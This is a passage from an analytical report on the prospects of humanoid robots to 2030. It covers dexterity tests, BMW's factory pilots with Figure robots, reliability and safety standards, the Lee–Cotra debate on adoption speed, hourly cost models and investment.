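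Google DeepMind's results with human-like hands partly support him. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports tests in which the company's Gemini Robotics 2 model controlled a humanoid with five-fingered hands. The robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, 36% of attempts to screw one in, 40% of attempts to close a ziplock bag and 32% of attempts to use a dustpan. People line up a bulb's thread partly by feel, so a missing sense of touch could explain much of the difference between the two bulb tasks. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presents a November successor as more dexterous and reliable, so these July figures may already be out of date.

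The best reply to Brooks is that good software can do a lot with simple hands. The same DeepMind model succeeded at 89.6% of precise insertion tasks when it controlled arms with two-fingered grippers. The robots running π0.7 all had such grippers, and they peeled vegetables, made espresso and turned a shirt inside out. Goldberg, who shares some of Brooks's doubts about humanoids, also argues that simple grippers often outperform human-like hands, according to The Investor's Podcast's *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg*. Figure has added touch sensors to its robots' fingertips and cameras to their palms, but the human video it trains on still doesn't record touch.

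Robots don't need to match human hands to be widely used. Millions of jobs consist largely of moving boxes, loading machines and carrying parts, and a robot could do many of them with a gripper that can't manage finer tasks such as buttoning a shirt. Brooks makes a good case that humanoids won't soon have human dexterity, though he has a commercial stake in the question because his company builds wheeled warehouse robots. The fact that it has customers suggests that useful robots don't need such dexterity, even if he is right that general-purpose humanoids do.

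### Is the body or the software the limit?

Having an expert control a robot remotely can help show whether its body or its software limits what it can do. If the expert can do a job that the robot's own model can't, the body is good enough for that job and the software needs to improve.

| Expert controlling the robot | Model controlling the same robot | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | Software |
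| Fails | Fails | Body, or the operator's controls |
| Fails | Succeeds | The operator's controls |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Neither, for this job |

Ai and colleagues ran a version of this test with shirt folding on heavy industrial arms. π0.7 had no laundry training on these arms. The ten operators averaged 375 hours of experience on other robots, but they hadn't folded shirts with these arms either. They succeeded in 80.6% of attempts and π0.7 in 80%, so the software was about as good as a skilled operator on a first try. The failures could come from the arms, the controls or the operators' lack of practice. If the same operators reached 99% after a week of practice, that would show the arms are good enough.

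Operators also can't feel what the robot touches, so when both they and the model fail, the cause may be missing sensors rather than weak or badly shaped fingers. Researchers could check this by having people use the robot's gripper by hand, since they would feel some of the forces through the handle. If people could then do the job, the gripper's shape would be adequate.

DeepMind's robot screwed in a light bulb with a five-fingered hand in only about 36% of attempts. A good next test would be to have expert operators try the same task with the same hand. If they succeeded 90% of the time, software would be the main limit. If they did no better than the robot, better training on existing data probably wouldn't help much, and developers would need better hands, sensors or controls.

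Whether today's robots can do enough useful work probably depends on the job. For folding, sorting and carrying, existing robot bodies seem good enough to do much more than they do now, and software is probably the main limit. For work that depends on touch, such as handling small fasteners or bags, hands are probably as much of a limit as software. Tesla has struggled with the hands of its humanoid, and UBTech's Walker S2 needs a person to change its hands or tools between tasks.

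The difference matters for 2030 because a company can send better software to every compatible robot it has sold, but it has to design, test and manufacture a better hand. UBTech's target of 80% of human productivity by the end of 2027 offers an early check. If existing Walker S2 robots reach it through software updates alone, their bodies were not the main obstacle to that work. If they reach it only with new hands and joints, developers will have less time to turn better AI into large numbers of useful robots by 2030.

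## How long does it take to get from a working prototype to routine use?

Even when a robot can do a job, an employer has to find out whether it can run all week, who will repair it and whether it is safe near staff. In the best-documented cases, humanoids reached a factory pilot within about a year of their first appearance. Going from a few pilot robots to a large fleet in routine use probably takes longer, and most carmakers haven't tried it yet.

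### From the laboratory to the factory floor

BMW Group puts each new humanoid through four steps. Its engineers assess the robot on paper, test it in the manufacturer's laboratory on real jobs from BMW plants, try it briefly in a plant and then run a pilot. The technology company Hexagon presented its humanoid AEON in June 2025. BMW first tried AEON at its Leipzig plant that December, planned a second test from April 2026 and scheduled the pilot for that summer, about a year after Hexagon presented the robot.

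Figure moved slightly faster at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where BMW Group ran a first trial of the Figure 02 humanoid for several weeks in 2024. According to Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the company delivered robots to the plant within six months of getting the model running, and had them on an active assembly line every working day within ten months. BMW found the move from laboratory to production quicker than expected, because movements trained in the laboratory soon worked reliably on full shifts. But BMW had chosen a favourable spot, a body shop that was already highly automated and whose staff had a lot of experience with new machines.

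The pilot was also small, with only two robots over 11 months, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025). Their 1,250 hours of running time equal 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of work at a single station.

At that station, a worker normally places three sheet-metal parts on a fixture, where ordinary robot arms weld them. Even this job is demanding. Figure wanted its robot to complete each cycle in 84 seconds, place the parts to within 5 millimetres, load all three correctly in more than 99% of cycles and need no human intervention during a shift. A ten-hour shift at that pace has about 430 cycles, so a robot that only just met the 99% target would load the parts wrongly about four times a shift and would have to notice and correct those mistakes itself to avoid human help.

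Figure published these targets but not how often the robots met them. The robots averaged one part every 50 seconds, or 150 seconds per three-part cycle. They probably spent some of that time waiting for the line, so they may still have met the 84-second limit whenever a car was ready.

BMW's next step at Spartanburg was another trial. In June 2026 it announced that the newer Figure 03 would start on a different job, taking unsorted parts out of large containers and putting them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them (Torka, *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*). Figure had already begun to retire Figure 02, so BMW couldn't simply order more of the robot it had tested. Buyers benefit when robots improve this fast, but they have to repeat at least some of the testing for every new model.

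### Testing for breakdowns

Engineers measure how often a machine breaks down by its mean time between failures, the average number of running hours from one failure to the next. A company with enough robots can measure this quickly, because running 100 robots for an hour gives as much information about random failures as running one robot for 100 hours.

If robots fail at random and at a constant rate, with a mean of M hours between failures, the chance that a group of them runs for a combined T hours without a failure is e^(−T/M). That chance falls to 5% when T is about 3M, so a test of 3M robot-hours with no failures lets engineers be 95% confident that the true mean is at least M. Showing a mean of 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 robot-hours, which 100 robots can complete in 30 hours. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4,700 robot-hours.

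The BMW pilot was too short to show much by this standard. Even if nothing had broken, 1,250 hours would have supported a claim of only about 420 hours between failures, or roughly eight weeks of ten-hour shifts. Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" without giving a number, and says the forearm failed most often.

Larger fleets can accumulate operating hours much faster. The roughly 1,000 Agibot humanoids due at Chimelong's theme parks by the end of 2026 would together run for 3,000 hours in a single morning. Guiding visitors probably strains a robot's joints less than lifting car parts, so factories would still want tests on their own tasks. Shops may be a harder test. According to IT Home, their stock changes often and some never close, which exposes faults that laboratory benchmarks miss.

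### Testing for wear

Testing more robots at once does little to reveal wear sooner. If a gearbox wears out after 2,000 hours, 100 robots can each run for 30 hours without trouble, and most of them would still fail within a few months of each other after the buyer has put them to use. To check that a part lasts 20,000 hours, engineers have to run it that long, which takes 2.3 years even if it never stops. A company that finished a design in January 2028 would complete that test in the spring of 2030.

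Engineers usually save time with an accelerated test, running the part under heavier loads, at higher speeds or in greater heat. If these conditions wear it out five times as fast, 20,000 hours of normal wear takes 4,000 hours, or about five and a half months. But the engineers have to know how much faster the part wears, and a harsh test can cause a different kind of failure than ordinary use would. Heat might ruin a lubricant that would have lasted for years in a normal warehouse, while the slow fatigue of a bending cable goes unnoticed.

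Companies can also sell robots before they know how long every part lasts. If a maker has shown that a gearbox survives 5,000 hours, it can replace the gearbox at that age and keep testing. The maker then pays for extra maintenance instead of delaying sales. But this approach becomes riskier as production speeds up. If output doubles every six months, three-quarters of all the robots ever built are less than a year old, so a maker could ship most of its fleet before a serious wear problem appeared in the first robots.

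Redesigns also set back testing. For Figure 03, the company removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist, because the forearm had caused the most trouble at BMW's Spartanburg plant. The new wrist is probably more reliable, but the old wrist's operating hours there are not good evidence of how long the new one will last.

### Uptime and repairs

Buyers care most about uptime, the share of planned working hours in which a robot is ready to work. Uptime depends on how often the robot breaks down and how long each repair takes. The figures below assume a robot that is scheduled for two eight-hour shifts a day, six days a week (about 5,000 hours a year), and fails once every 1,000 hours.

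| Uptime demanded | Downtime allowed per year | Average time allowed per repair |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50 hours | about 10 hours |
| 99.9% | 5 hours | about 1 hour |
| 99.99% | 30 minutes | about 6 minutes |

A technician based in the same region could meet the 99% demand. Nobody can diagnose and replace a broken joint in six minutes, so 99.99% requires a different approach. To reach 99.99% with two-hour repairs, a robot would have to run for an average of 20,000 hours between failures, and showing that would take about 60,000 robot-hours of operation. A factory could more easily keep a spare robot ready to take over. This would be expensive for small sites, because one spare adds 50% to the cost of a fleet of two working robots but only 5% to the cost of a fleet of 20.

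Repair work also grows with the number of robots. If a million humanoids each ran 16 hours a day and broke down once every 1,000 hours, about 16,000 would need repairs every day. If a technician could fix two a day, the makers would need 8,000 technicians on duty, or one for every 125 robots. The makers could probably train that many people within a few years, but they would also have to station them and stock spare parts near the customers. A warehouse with five robots would have a breakdown about every 12 days, too seldom to justify employing its own technician. Large sites, and cities with many small ones, are therefore likely to get humanoids first.

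### A robot that falls when its power is cut

The usual way to make a factory robot safe in an emergency is to cut its power. Brakes then lock the joints and the arm stops. A two-legged robot needs power to balance, so the same emergency stop can make it fall on someone. Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid is 190 centimetres tall and weighs 90 kilograms, according to Világgazdaság's *400 ezer új kolléga érkezik a Toyotához, egyikük sem kér fizetést* (2026). If its centre of mass dropped by 80 centimetres, the robot would release about as much energy as a 10-kilogram toolbox falling seven metres.

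A humanoid could crouch or sit before it switches off, but it needs working motors, sensors and a controller to do so, and one of these may be the part that failed. Makers can add a backup battery and controller, which increase the cost and weight. Employers can also keep people at least the robot's height away, but that gives up much of the benefit of a robot that fits into spaces built for humans. A wide, wheeled base that stays upright without power largely avoids the problem. Toyota's experimental Eley robot has wheels instead of legs and weighs only 50 kilograms.

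No finished international standard covers the dangers of a balancing robot in a factory. The main standard for factory robots, ISO 10218, got a new edition in February 2025. Its first part covers the robot as an "incomplete machine" and doesn't apply where the public has access, according to ISO (2025). Whoever installs the robot has to make the complete workstation safe. According to a proposal for a new standard by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and a third standard, ISO 13482, isn't meant for industrial settings.

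The proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, applies to industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they use legs or wheels. It was a working draft in June 2025, according to ISO (2025). A year later ISO listed it as a committee draft, which national standards bodies comment on. ISO normally asks its members to vote on at least one more draft before publication, so the standard looks unlikely to be finished before 2027. It will cover only the robot itself. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on integrating such robots into a workplace, which employers will need just as much.

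A new Machinery Regulation is due to apply in the EU from January 2027. EU law generally presumes that a machine meets legal requirements if it follows a recognised European standard. European standards bodies started work on their own version of the balancing-robot standard in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*. Until they finish, the maker of a two-legged robot has to show in some other way that a fall won't endanger workers.

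The missing standard hasn't stopped companies from using humanoids in factories, as BMW's pilots show. They can assess the risks of each site themselves and fence the robot off where necessary. This is manageable for two robots at one plant, but slow for an employer with 50 sites, which would have to repeat much of the work at each one, so the lack of a standard will delay large roll-outs more than pilots. It also affects industry more than the theme parks, shops and pharmacies that have taken many of the humanoids shipped in 2026, because the draft standard covers only workplaces that the public can't freely enter.

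### Preparing the site and the staff

Preparing a site can be as much work as testing the robot, but how long it takes is poorly documented. BMW says it had to involve its IT, workplace safety, production and logistics teams early in the Spartanburg trial. In McKinsey's podcast *The robotics revolution*, Marc Theermann of Boston Dynamics says the tasks include Wi-Fi coverage, changes to IT systems and an agreement with the workers' council. He thinks companies should practise with simpler mobile robots now because they can't "instantly go from zero to humanoid".

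Etienne Lacroix, whose company Vention sells automation equipment, says on the same podcast that people still do much of this work by hand. A specialist who installs a robot has to learn separate programs for the robot, the factory's control computers and the design of the workstation. Often nobody knows whether the result will work until the company has bought, assembled and tested it. Ujjwal Kumar of Teradyne Robotics replies that engineers can now find many of the faults beforehand in a detailed simulation of the workstation.

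Many companies lack the staff for this. McKinsey's Ani Kelkar reports that 61% of executives in a survey named a lack of in-house skills as a main barrier, even when they had found a good business case. Around 40% said the business value of their pilots had been unclear. All the speakers sell robots, automation or advice and have an interest in persuading companies to start early, so their account of the difficulties is more credible than their optimism.

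Staff also have to learn to work near the robots and what to do when one stops or falls. An American standard published in 2026 sets out what companies that use industrial mobile robots must do to operate them safely, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. A dispute over jobs could also delay a roll-out, even after the robots have passed every technical test. Workers at Hyundai organised a strike against the use of robots after the group's chairman, Chung Eui-sun, talked about speeding up its shift to physical AI. Boston Dynamics could make up to 30,000 Atlas robots in 2028, and Hyundai's plant in Georgia is likely to be among the first to use them.

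General-purpose robots could reduce this work over time. A conventional robot cell (an arm with its surrounding equipment) is often custom-built for one task, while a humanoid that has learned to load one welding fixture might need only a little extra training at the next plant. BMW's quick transfer from laboratory to assembly line is encouraging, but it is limited evidence because it involved only one task at one plant.

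### From pilots to fleets

Some reports have made the move from pilots to fleets look much closer than it is. In December 2026, Vedomosti wrongly claimed that Toyota was putting 400,000 humanoids into its plants. Toyota had told investors that it, its group companies and its major suppliers would need around 400,000 robots to automate their factories, according to Leussink in *Toyota estimates factory automation could cost $6.4 billion per year from 2028*. That estimate includes robots of every kind and replacements for old machines, and Toyota didn't commit to buying them. So far it has seven Agility humanoids at its plant in Woodstock, Ontario, where they have worked since April 2026.

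UBTech has raised its 2026 shipment forecast for the Walker S series of industrial humanoids to 5,000. It sells these robots mostly to carmakers and electronics manufacturers. Counterpoint's figures imply that UBTech shipped only about 4,200 humanoids of all kinds between January and September, and many of those were lifelike robots for reception desks and exhibitions. To meet its forecast, it would have to deliver a large share of the 5,000 in the last three months of the year. Even if it does, many of the robots could go into trials, as most industrial humanoids still do.

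Executives expect humanoids to take longer to reach large-scale use than physical AI in general. The Capgemini Research Institute, part of a consulting group, surveyed 1,678 executives across 15 industries for its report *Physical AI* (2026). It found that 27% of their organisations were already deploying or scaling some form of physical AI, and 65% expected to reach scale within five years. Although 78% expected to use humanoids at scale eventually, they thought it would take seven years on average, or until about 2033. Only 30% thought humanoids would be viable general-purpose workers within three to five years.

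These answers are weak evidence about 2030, because most of the executives have probably never run a humanoid pilot. Even if the average is seven years, a minority of companies could take only three or four, and those companies would buy most of the humanoids in use by 2030.

As a rough estimate from the documented cases, such an early buyer takes up to a year to reach a pilot and nearly another year to run it. A second pilot with an improved model, followed by a gradual roll-out, might take two more years, but this is a guess because BMW has not yet gone beyond pilots. On that schedule, a robot that first ran in 2026 could be in routine use at several large employers by 2030, while one that first appeared in 2029 would still be in trials. Companies could save time by preparing their sites during the pilot or by copying a task already proven at another plant.

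### Lee and Cotra on how fast robots can spread

Timothy Lee and Ajeya Cotra disagree about how much these practical steps will delay the spread of robots. In Asterisk, they discussed "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems with enough robots, mines and factories to keep growing without human help. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20. Self-sufficiency requires far more than wide use does, but their reasons apply to both.

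Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. He doesn't think such a prototype exists yet. His main example is Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver food along pavements at four miles an hour. When he saw them at George Mason University six years earlier, they worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still far from everywhere, even though Lee thinks they needed no major breakthrough in hardware.

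Starship shows that a working robot can spread slowly, but it isn't clear how much of the delay would apply to humanoids. Lee can't say exactly why the company didn't grow faster, but he suspects a combination of repairs, the human labour needed for maintenance and low profit margins. If the margins were the main problem, a factory robot that replaced a well-paid worker on two shifts might spread much faster than one that delivers meals. A pavement robot also has to cope with pedestrians, kerbs and weather, which a warehouse robot can mostly avoid. Lee chose a slow case, so we would need to compare it with robots that spread quickly, such as robot vacuum cleaners, before drawing a general rule.

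Theermann, whose company has an interest in fast adoption, has apparently given a similar estimate. The host of the McKinsey podcast recalls him saying that it takes a decade to get from a prototype to full-scale adoption in the workplace. A decade counted from BMW's first humanoid trial in 2024 would end in 2034.

Lee's estimate is less pessimistic about 2030 than it sounds, because it is for reaching the "transformative" level. Growing from the roughly 57,000 humanoids shipped by September 2026 to 100 million in 10 to 20 years would mean doubling the total every 11 to 22 months. At a steady rate, the total would reach about 280,000 to 1.4 million by the end of 2030, a range that spans the upper limit for "scarce". This generously assumes that Lee's 10 to 20 years have already begun. However, growth usually slows as a market matures, so the early years could be faster than the average.

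Cotra suspects that software is the main limit. If so, AI systems may already have many bodies to operate by the time the software is good enough, because manufacturers are making more humanoids every year. She asks Lee whether he would extrapolate a clear production trend, as people do for solar panels and batteries, once everyone agreed that robot bodies were as good as human ones. Lee accepts that costs would then fall fairly predictably with each doubling of production, but he thinks repairs are a separate problem. He gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out.

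Cotra's argument is strong for work that existing robot hardware can already do, such as carrying and sorting, but the number of such robots is still small. If all 57,000 humanoids shipped so far could run day and night at human pace, they would do the work of about 240,000 people. Many are small models for shows and classrooms, which couldn't lift much no matter how good their software became.

Better software could also make Lee's repair problem more urgent. A robot that performs for two hours a day takes nearly seven years to run for 5,000 hours, but one that works two shifts a day in a factory takes only one year. Robots that last long enough for today's light use might start to wear out soon after they become useful. In the earlier example of a million humanoids, if each robot broke down weekly, employers would need one technician for every 14 robots, nine times as many as if each broke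 down every 1,000 hours. That would probably be too expensive for most employers.

Repairability can improve with experience, though, just as costs do. Figure found the weak point in its robot's forearm during a pilot with only two machines and redesigned the forearm for the next model. A maker with thousands of robots in factories would find such faults much sooner. Lee's concern therefore better supports a delay of a few years, for several rounds of redesign, than a delay of 20. Cotra may be right that software will determine when demand takes off, but the first large fleets will still have to be redesigned several times.

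Cotra and Lee mostly agree about what to watch. Cotra wants to see how quickly robot hands improve and how many humanoids manufacturers produce. Lee would add the cost of the robots and how easy they are to repair. He also says that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even unimpressive ones, would suggest he was wrong. The growth in shipments in 2026 is only weak evidence against him, because a breakdown does little harm at a show or a reception desk. If BMW's trial of Figure 03 led to an order for several hundred robots by the end of 2027, and those robots ran for months between repairs, Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years would start to look too long.

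## Do the costs justify the capital?

Large orders from employers and investment in the factories to fill them both depend on how much an hour of robot work costs. At 2026 prices, an industrial humanoid that works at half a person's pace probably costs slightly more than an American warehouse worker. A robot that was much cheaper, or as fast as a person, would easily undercut that worker.

### The cost of an hour of robot work

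Let P be the robot's purchase price, N its life in years, H the hours it works each year and m its yearly maintenance as a share of the price. Let E be the hourly cost of electricity and computing, W the hourly cost of a supervisor, k the number of robots each supervisor looks after, and s the robot's speed relative to a person. The robot then does an hour's worth of human work for:

[P × (1/N + m) / H + E + W/k] / s

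Dividing by s matters because a robot at half a person's pace needs two hours to do one hour's work.

This worked example uses Todd's assumptions that a robot costs about $100,000, lasts three years, needs maintenance costing a third of its price each year and uses 3 cents of electricity an hour. A human worker costs an employer about $30 an hour, the figure Agility Robotics uses when comparing workers with its humanoid, Digit (Beer, 2026, *AI Is Getting a Body*). The other inputs are assumptions: 5,000 working hours a year (two shifts, six days a week), $1 an hour for computing, one supervisor for every ten robots, and half of human pace, the top of the range that UBTech gave for its Walker S2.

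| Cost per hour | $100,000 robot | $10,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase and maintenance | $13.33 | $1.33 |
| Electricity and computing | $1.03 | $1.03 |
| Supervision | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Total per hour of running | $17.36 | $5.36 |
| Total per hour of human work, at half pace | about $34.70 | about $10.70 |

Cutting the robot's price by 90% lowers the cost of the work by only 69%, because supervision and computing still cost the same. Doubling or halving one input at a time shows which input affects the cost of the work most.

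| Change to one input | $100,000 robot | $10,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $34.70 | $10.70 |
| Robot works at full human pace | $17.40 | $5.40 |
| Price halves | $21.40 | $9.40 |
| Robot lasts six years | $28.10 | $10.10 |
| Each supervisor looks after 20 robots | $31.70 | $7.70 |
| Robot works only 2,500 hours a year | $61.40 | $13.40 |

Speed has the largest effect at the lower price. At the higher price, working hours matter almost as much, because an expensive robot loses value even when idle. Once the price is $10,000, halving it again saves little, and supervision makes up more than half of the running cost. If every robot needed its own supervisor, each hour of human work would cost about $62 even if the robot were free.

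The payback period is even more sensitive to speed. At half human pace, the $100,000 robot replaces $75,000 of labour a year and costs about $53,500 a year to maintain, run and supervise. It would take 4.6 years to pay for itself, but it lasts only three. At full human pace, it would pay for itself in about a year. A modest improvement in software could therefore turn a poor investment into a very good one, and many buyers could conclude this at about the same time.

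The result also depends on local wages. If workers and supervisors cost $8 an hour, the $100,000 robot's cost falls to about $30 an hour, nearly four times the worker's. The $10,000 robot would cost about $6.30 an hour, still slightly less than a person. Factories in low-wage countries therefore need much cheaper robots than American factories do.

These examples leave out installation, which can cost more than the robot. Setup and later re-engineering make up roughly 75% of the total cost of owning a traditional industrial robot, according to the consultancy BCG, which thinks newer software could halve those costs. A humanoid that learns a new job from a few demonstrations might save more. But a $10,000 humanoid working at half pace would take about two years to pay for itself, instead of about ten weeks, if it needed $100,000 of preparation at each workstation.

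### Todd's route to a dollar an hour

A learning curve describes how unit cost falls by the same share each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles. Costs fall because engineers simplify the design, workers and machines waste less, and suppliers can make parts in bulk. If that share is r, the cost after n doublings is the starting cost multiplied by (1 − r)^n.

Todd assumes that the cost per unit falls 20% with each doubling of production, the rate he gives for solar energy, and notes that estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%. Ten doublings multiply production by 1,024 and the cost per unit by 0.8^10, or 0.107, so a $100,000 robot would then cost about $10,700, which he rounds to $10,000. At 5% per doubling the robot would cost about $60,000, and at 40% about $600.

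Todd then assumes that a $10,000 robot works day and night for three years. That is 26,280 hours, so the purchase price comes to about 38 cents an hour, and maintenance adds about the same. Electricity adds 3 cents. Computing might cost as much as $10 an hour at first, but if its cost falls by two-thirds every year, it will be about a cent after six years. The total would then be about 80 cents an hour.

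Todd thinks the price could eventually fall much further, because a humanoid contains only about a tenth of the material in a car. That suggests a price of $1,000, which he doubles to allow for the difficulty of making precise moving parts. At $2,000, the robot would cost less than 20 cents an hour. At that cost, he expects demand for about a billion robots a year if they can replace people in physical jobs. He expects less demand if the robots are unreliable, which he thinks is likely at first.

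The worked example above also assumes a $10,000 robot, but its cost comes to $10.70 an hour, more than 13 times Todd's result. Working two shifts instead of day and night adds less than 60 cents, and more expensive computing adds about a dollar. Supervision adds $3, and working at half human pace then doubles the total. Most of the difference therefore comes from the robot's lack of skill. A robot that worked at human pace without a supervisor would cost about $2.40 an hour, even on two shifts.

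Todd's assumption about working hours is far from current practice. During their pilot at BMW's Spartanburg plant, the Figure robots ran for only about 16% of the hours available to a single robot working day and night. *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* says Agility Robotics' robots have run for over 65,000 hours in total, equivalent to 13 robots working two shifts for a year. Pilots aren't designed to maximise working hours, so these figures don't show how many hours the robots could work.

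The three-year lifetime may be optimistic for some parts. Advanced robotic hands last less than a year in heavy use, according to Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a consultancy's study based partly on industry interviews. But Roland Berger projects that a full-size humanoid's hands will cost about $1,400 by 2035. Todd's maintenance allowance for a $10,000 robot is about $3,300 a year, enough for two new sets of hands at that price with a little left over for other repairs. His estimate could still hold with short-lived hands if they became that cheap.

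The learning curve probably won't bring full-size humanoids down from $100,000 to $10,000 by 2030. That would take ten doublings of total shipments, from the roughly 57,000 humanoids shipped by September 2026 to about 58 million. If shipments tripled every year and the total reached about 6 million, or fewer than seven doublings, the price would fall to about $22,000. If the total reached 1.5 million, the price would fall to about $35,000. Either price would be low enough for many American employers. Even working at half a human's pace, the $22,000 robot would do an hour of human work for about $14.

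SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* estimates that building the same robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much in the United States as in China. American rules now block many new foreign-made robots, so American buyers might pay considerably more than the global learning curve implies.

### What robots cost in 2026

Some humanoids already sell for close to Todd's $10,000. *Humanoid Robot Price* (Fankhauser, 2026), a guide from a robot seller, lists the Unitree G1 at $13,500 and the Noetix Bumi at $1,400, while industrial models cost more than $150,000. Roland Berger describes entry-level humanoids as 120 to 140 centimetres tall and able to do a limited range of simple tasks, whereas Digit 5 can repeatedly lift 22.7 kilograms. The G1's price is evidence that a walking body with motors, sensors and a computer can be cheap, but a G1 can't replace a Digit in a warehouse.

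Many industrial customers will rent their robots. *Diving into Agility Robotics' debut filings* (Sankar, 2026) gives a monthly fee of $8,500 for Digit 5. If human labor costs $30 an hour, the robot has to replace 283 hours of it a month to cover the rent, which is more than one and a half full-time jobs. A robot running two shifts, or about 417 hours a month, would need to work at 68% of human pace to do this. At half of human pace, it would have to run for almost 19 hours every day.

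Charging time therefore affects whether the robot is worth renting. The older Digit 4 ran for only two hours per hour of charging, according to Agility Robotics, which limited it to 16 hours of work a day. Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes and charges in nine, so it could work nearly 22 hours a day. At this rent, a robot working at half a person's pace could break even against a $30-an-hour worker only with the new charging system.

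Beer reports that Agility puts the cost of running a Digit at $10 to $12 an hour and expects it to fall to $2 or $3 as production grows. He invests in robotics, but he discounts these numbers because Agility published them while preparing to list its shares. He also says buyers should compare the cost per hour of completed work, not per hour of operation. He guesses that robots will win jobs such as moving containers at $12 per hour of completed work, most warehouse work at $6, and many neighbouring jobs at $3. By those thresholds, the $10,000 robot in the example would be cheap enough to move containers at half pace and to do most warehouse work at full pace.

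Comparing a robot's cost with a worker's wage can also understate or overstate demand. An employer who can't fill a night shift would otherwise get no output from it, so even an expensive robot could be worthwhile. For simple transport, however, driverless carts already do much of the work, and Roland Berger concludes that companies often use humanoids there to learn about the technology, even though they save little or no money.

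Revenue from renting humanoids is still tiny. Agility had $1.8 million of sales and an operating loss of $140 million in 2025, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). At $8,500 a month per robot, those sales equal a year's rent on about 18 robots. The company also reports more than $300 million of "committed" orders, but GeekWire found that the contract terms leave little certainty. The figure comes from a three-year contract for 1,000 robots with one undisclosed customer, and it depends on Agility reaching certain milestones.

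### Is capital scarce or cautious?

Investors have funded humanoids much faster than employers have deployed them. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* reports that investment rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025, although the publication had predicted that it would trail off. The data firm Dealroom puts the 2025 total at $3.2 billion, according to Mean CEO. Humanoid companies raised another $4.39 billion in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the data firm Tracxn in Xataka's *2026 marca el inicio de la meteórica carrera de los robots humanoides* (2026).

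Tracxn's total since 2017 is $9.4 billion, close to the roughly $10 billion that Roland Berger reported in April 2026. Robotics as a whole has raised several times more. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* counts $27.6 billion of venture capital in 2025, while F-Prime's *State of Robotics 2026* counts about $20 billion for American, European and Israeli companies, a record.

Making millions of humanoids a year would take far more than the roughly $10 billion that investors have put into humanoid companies so far. Selling three million robots a year at $25,000 each would bring in $75 billion. As a rough guess, factories and parts plants might cost between 50 cents and a dollar per dollar of yearly sales, or about $40 billion to $75 billion. If the makers rented out the robots, someone would also have to pay to build them before most of the rent arrived. The total would be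 on the order of $100 billion.

The world's largest technology companies could afford a $100 billion expansion of robot production. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, based on their first-quarter earnings (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). That is about $2 billion a day, so humanoid companies have raised less since 2017 than these four planned to spend in five days. The expansion would cost about a seventh of the year's spending, and companies could spread it over several years.

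The four companies' planned spending was also 77% higher than their spending in 2025. Companies can evidently increase their investment by very large sums within a year when executives expect customers to pay for the result. These companies are spending the money on data centres, so the same money may not be available for robots, but the world clearly has $100 billion to invest.

Investors are cautious about funding factories, even when they are enthusiastic about robotics companies. Figure's latest funding round valued it at $39 billion, more than the roughly $36 billion market value of Fanuc, the world's largest maker of industrial robots, according to the investment firm Activant Capital. Fanuc has about $5.5 billion in annual revenue, while Activant describes Figure as "pre-revenue". Venture investors can accept a high chance of losing everything for a small chance of owning the leading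 company in a huge market. A bank that lends money for a factory doesn't share in that success, so it needs firm orders.

Renting makes this problem harder, as Sankar points out, because Agility keeps the robots on its own books and has to finance them before it collects the rent. If each cost $100,000 to build, a fleet of 10,000 would need $1 billion. The merger that took Agility public in November 2026 and the related financing raised about $465 million before expenses, of which Agility had already received $100 million (Gonzales, 2026, *Nvidia-Backed Agility Robotics Goes Public at $2.5B in Humanoid Robot Milestone*). Lenders finance lorries and aircraft because they know how long these last and what a used one is worth. Nobody knows this about humanoids yet, but the wear tests and long pilots that employers need would also give lenders this information and make borrowing cheaper.

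### Subsidies and the risk of a bubble

The research firm Interact Analysis doubts that many humanoids will earn back their cost by 2030. It says present demand comes from subsidies, small deployments and strategic partnerships, and it expects the commercial turning point in 2032, according to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15bn by 2035* (2026). Its forecast for 2035 implies an average price of about $21,000. In the worked example, a robot at that price would do an hour of human work for less than $14, even at half a person's pace. Price alone therefore can't explain why Interact Analysis expects the turning point so late. Its conditions for reaching that point include better AI, reliable work without human help and clearer regulation, and it lists durability and insurance among the obstacles.

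BCG warns that humanoids could become "one of the largest misallocations of industrial capital in recent years" if the more ambitious forecasts fail. China's state planning agency has also warned of a bubble, even though Chinese government bodies are important buyers. China's many smaller humanoid makers can't all find enough customers while the two or three leaders take most of the sales. Outside China, failures have already begun. Beer reports that K-Scale Labs closed in November 2025 and Cartwheel Robotics the following February, and that Sanctuary AI gave up making its own hardware in June.

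Optimists can reply that subsidies also supported solar panels and batteries when they were too expensive for most buyers. Subsidised sales paid for larger factories, production experience lowered the cost, and customers then bought the cheaper products without subsidies. SemiAnalysis argues that Chinese manufacturers used scale this way in both industries and expects them to do the same with robots. On this view, selling humanoids to theme parks helps pay for the factories that will later make motors for warehouse robots.

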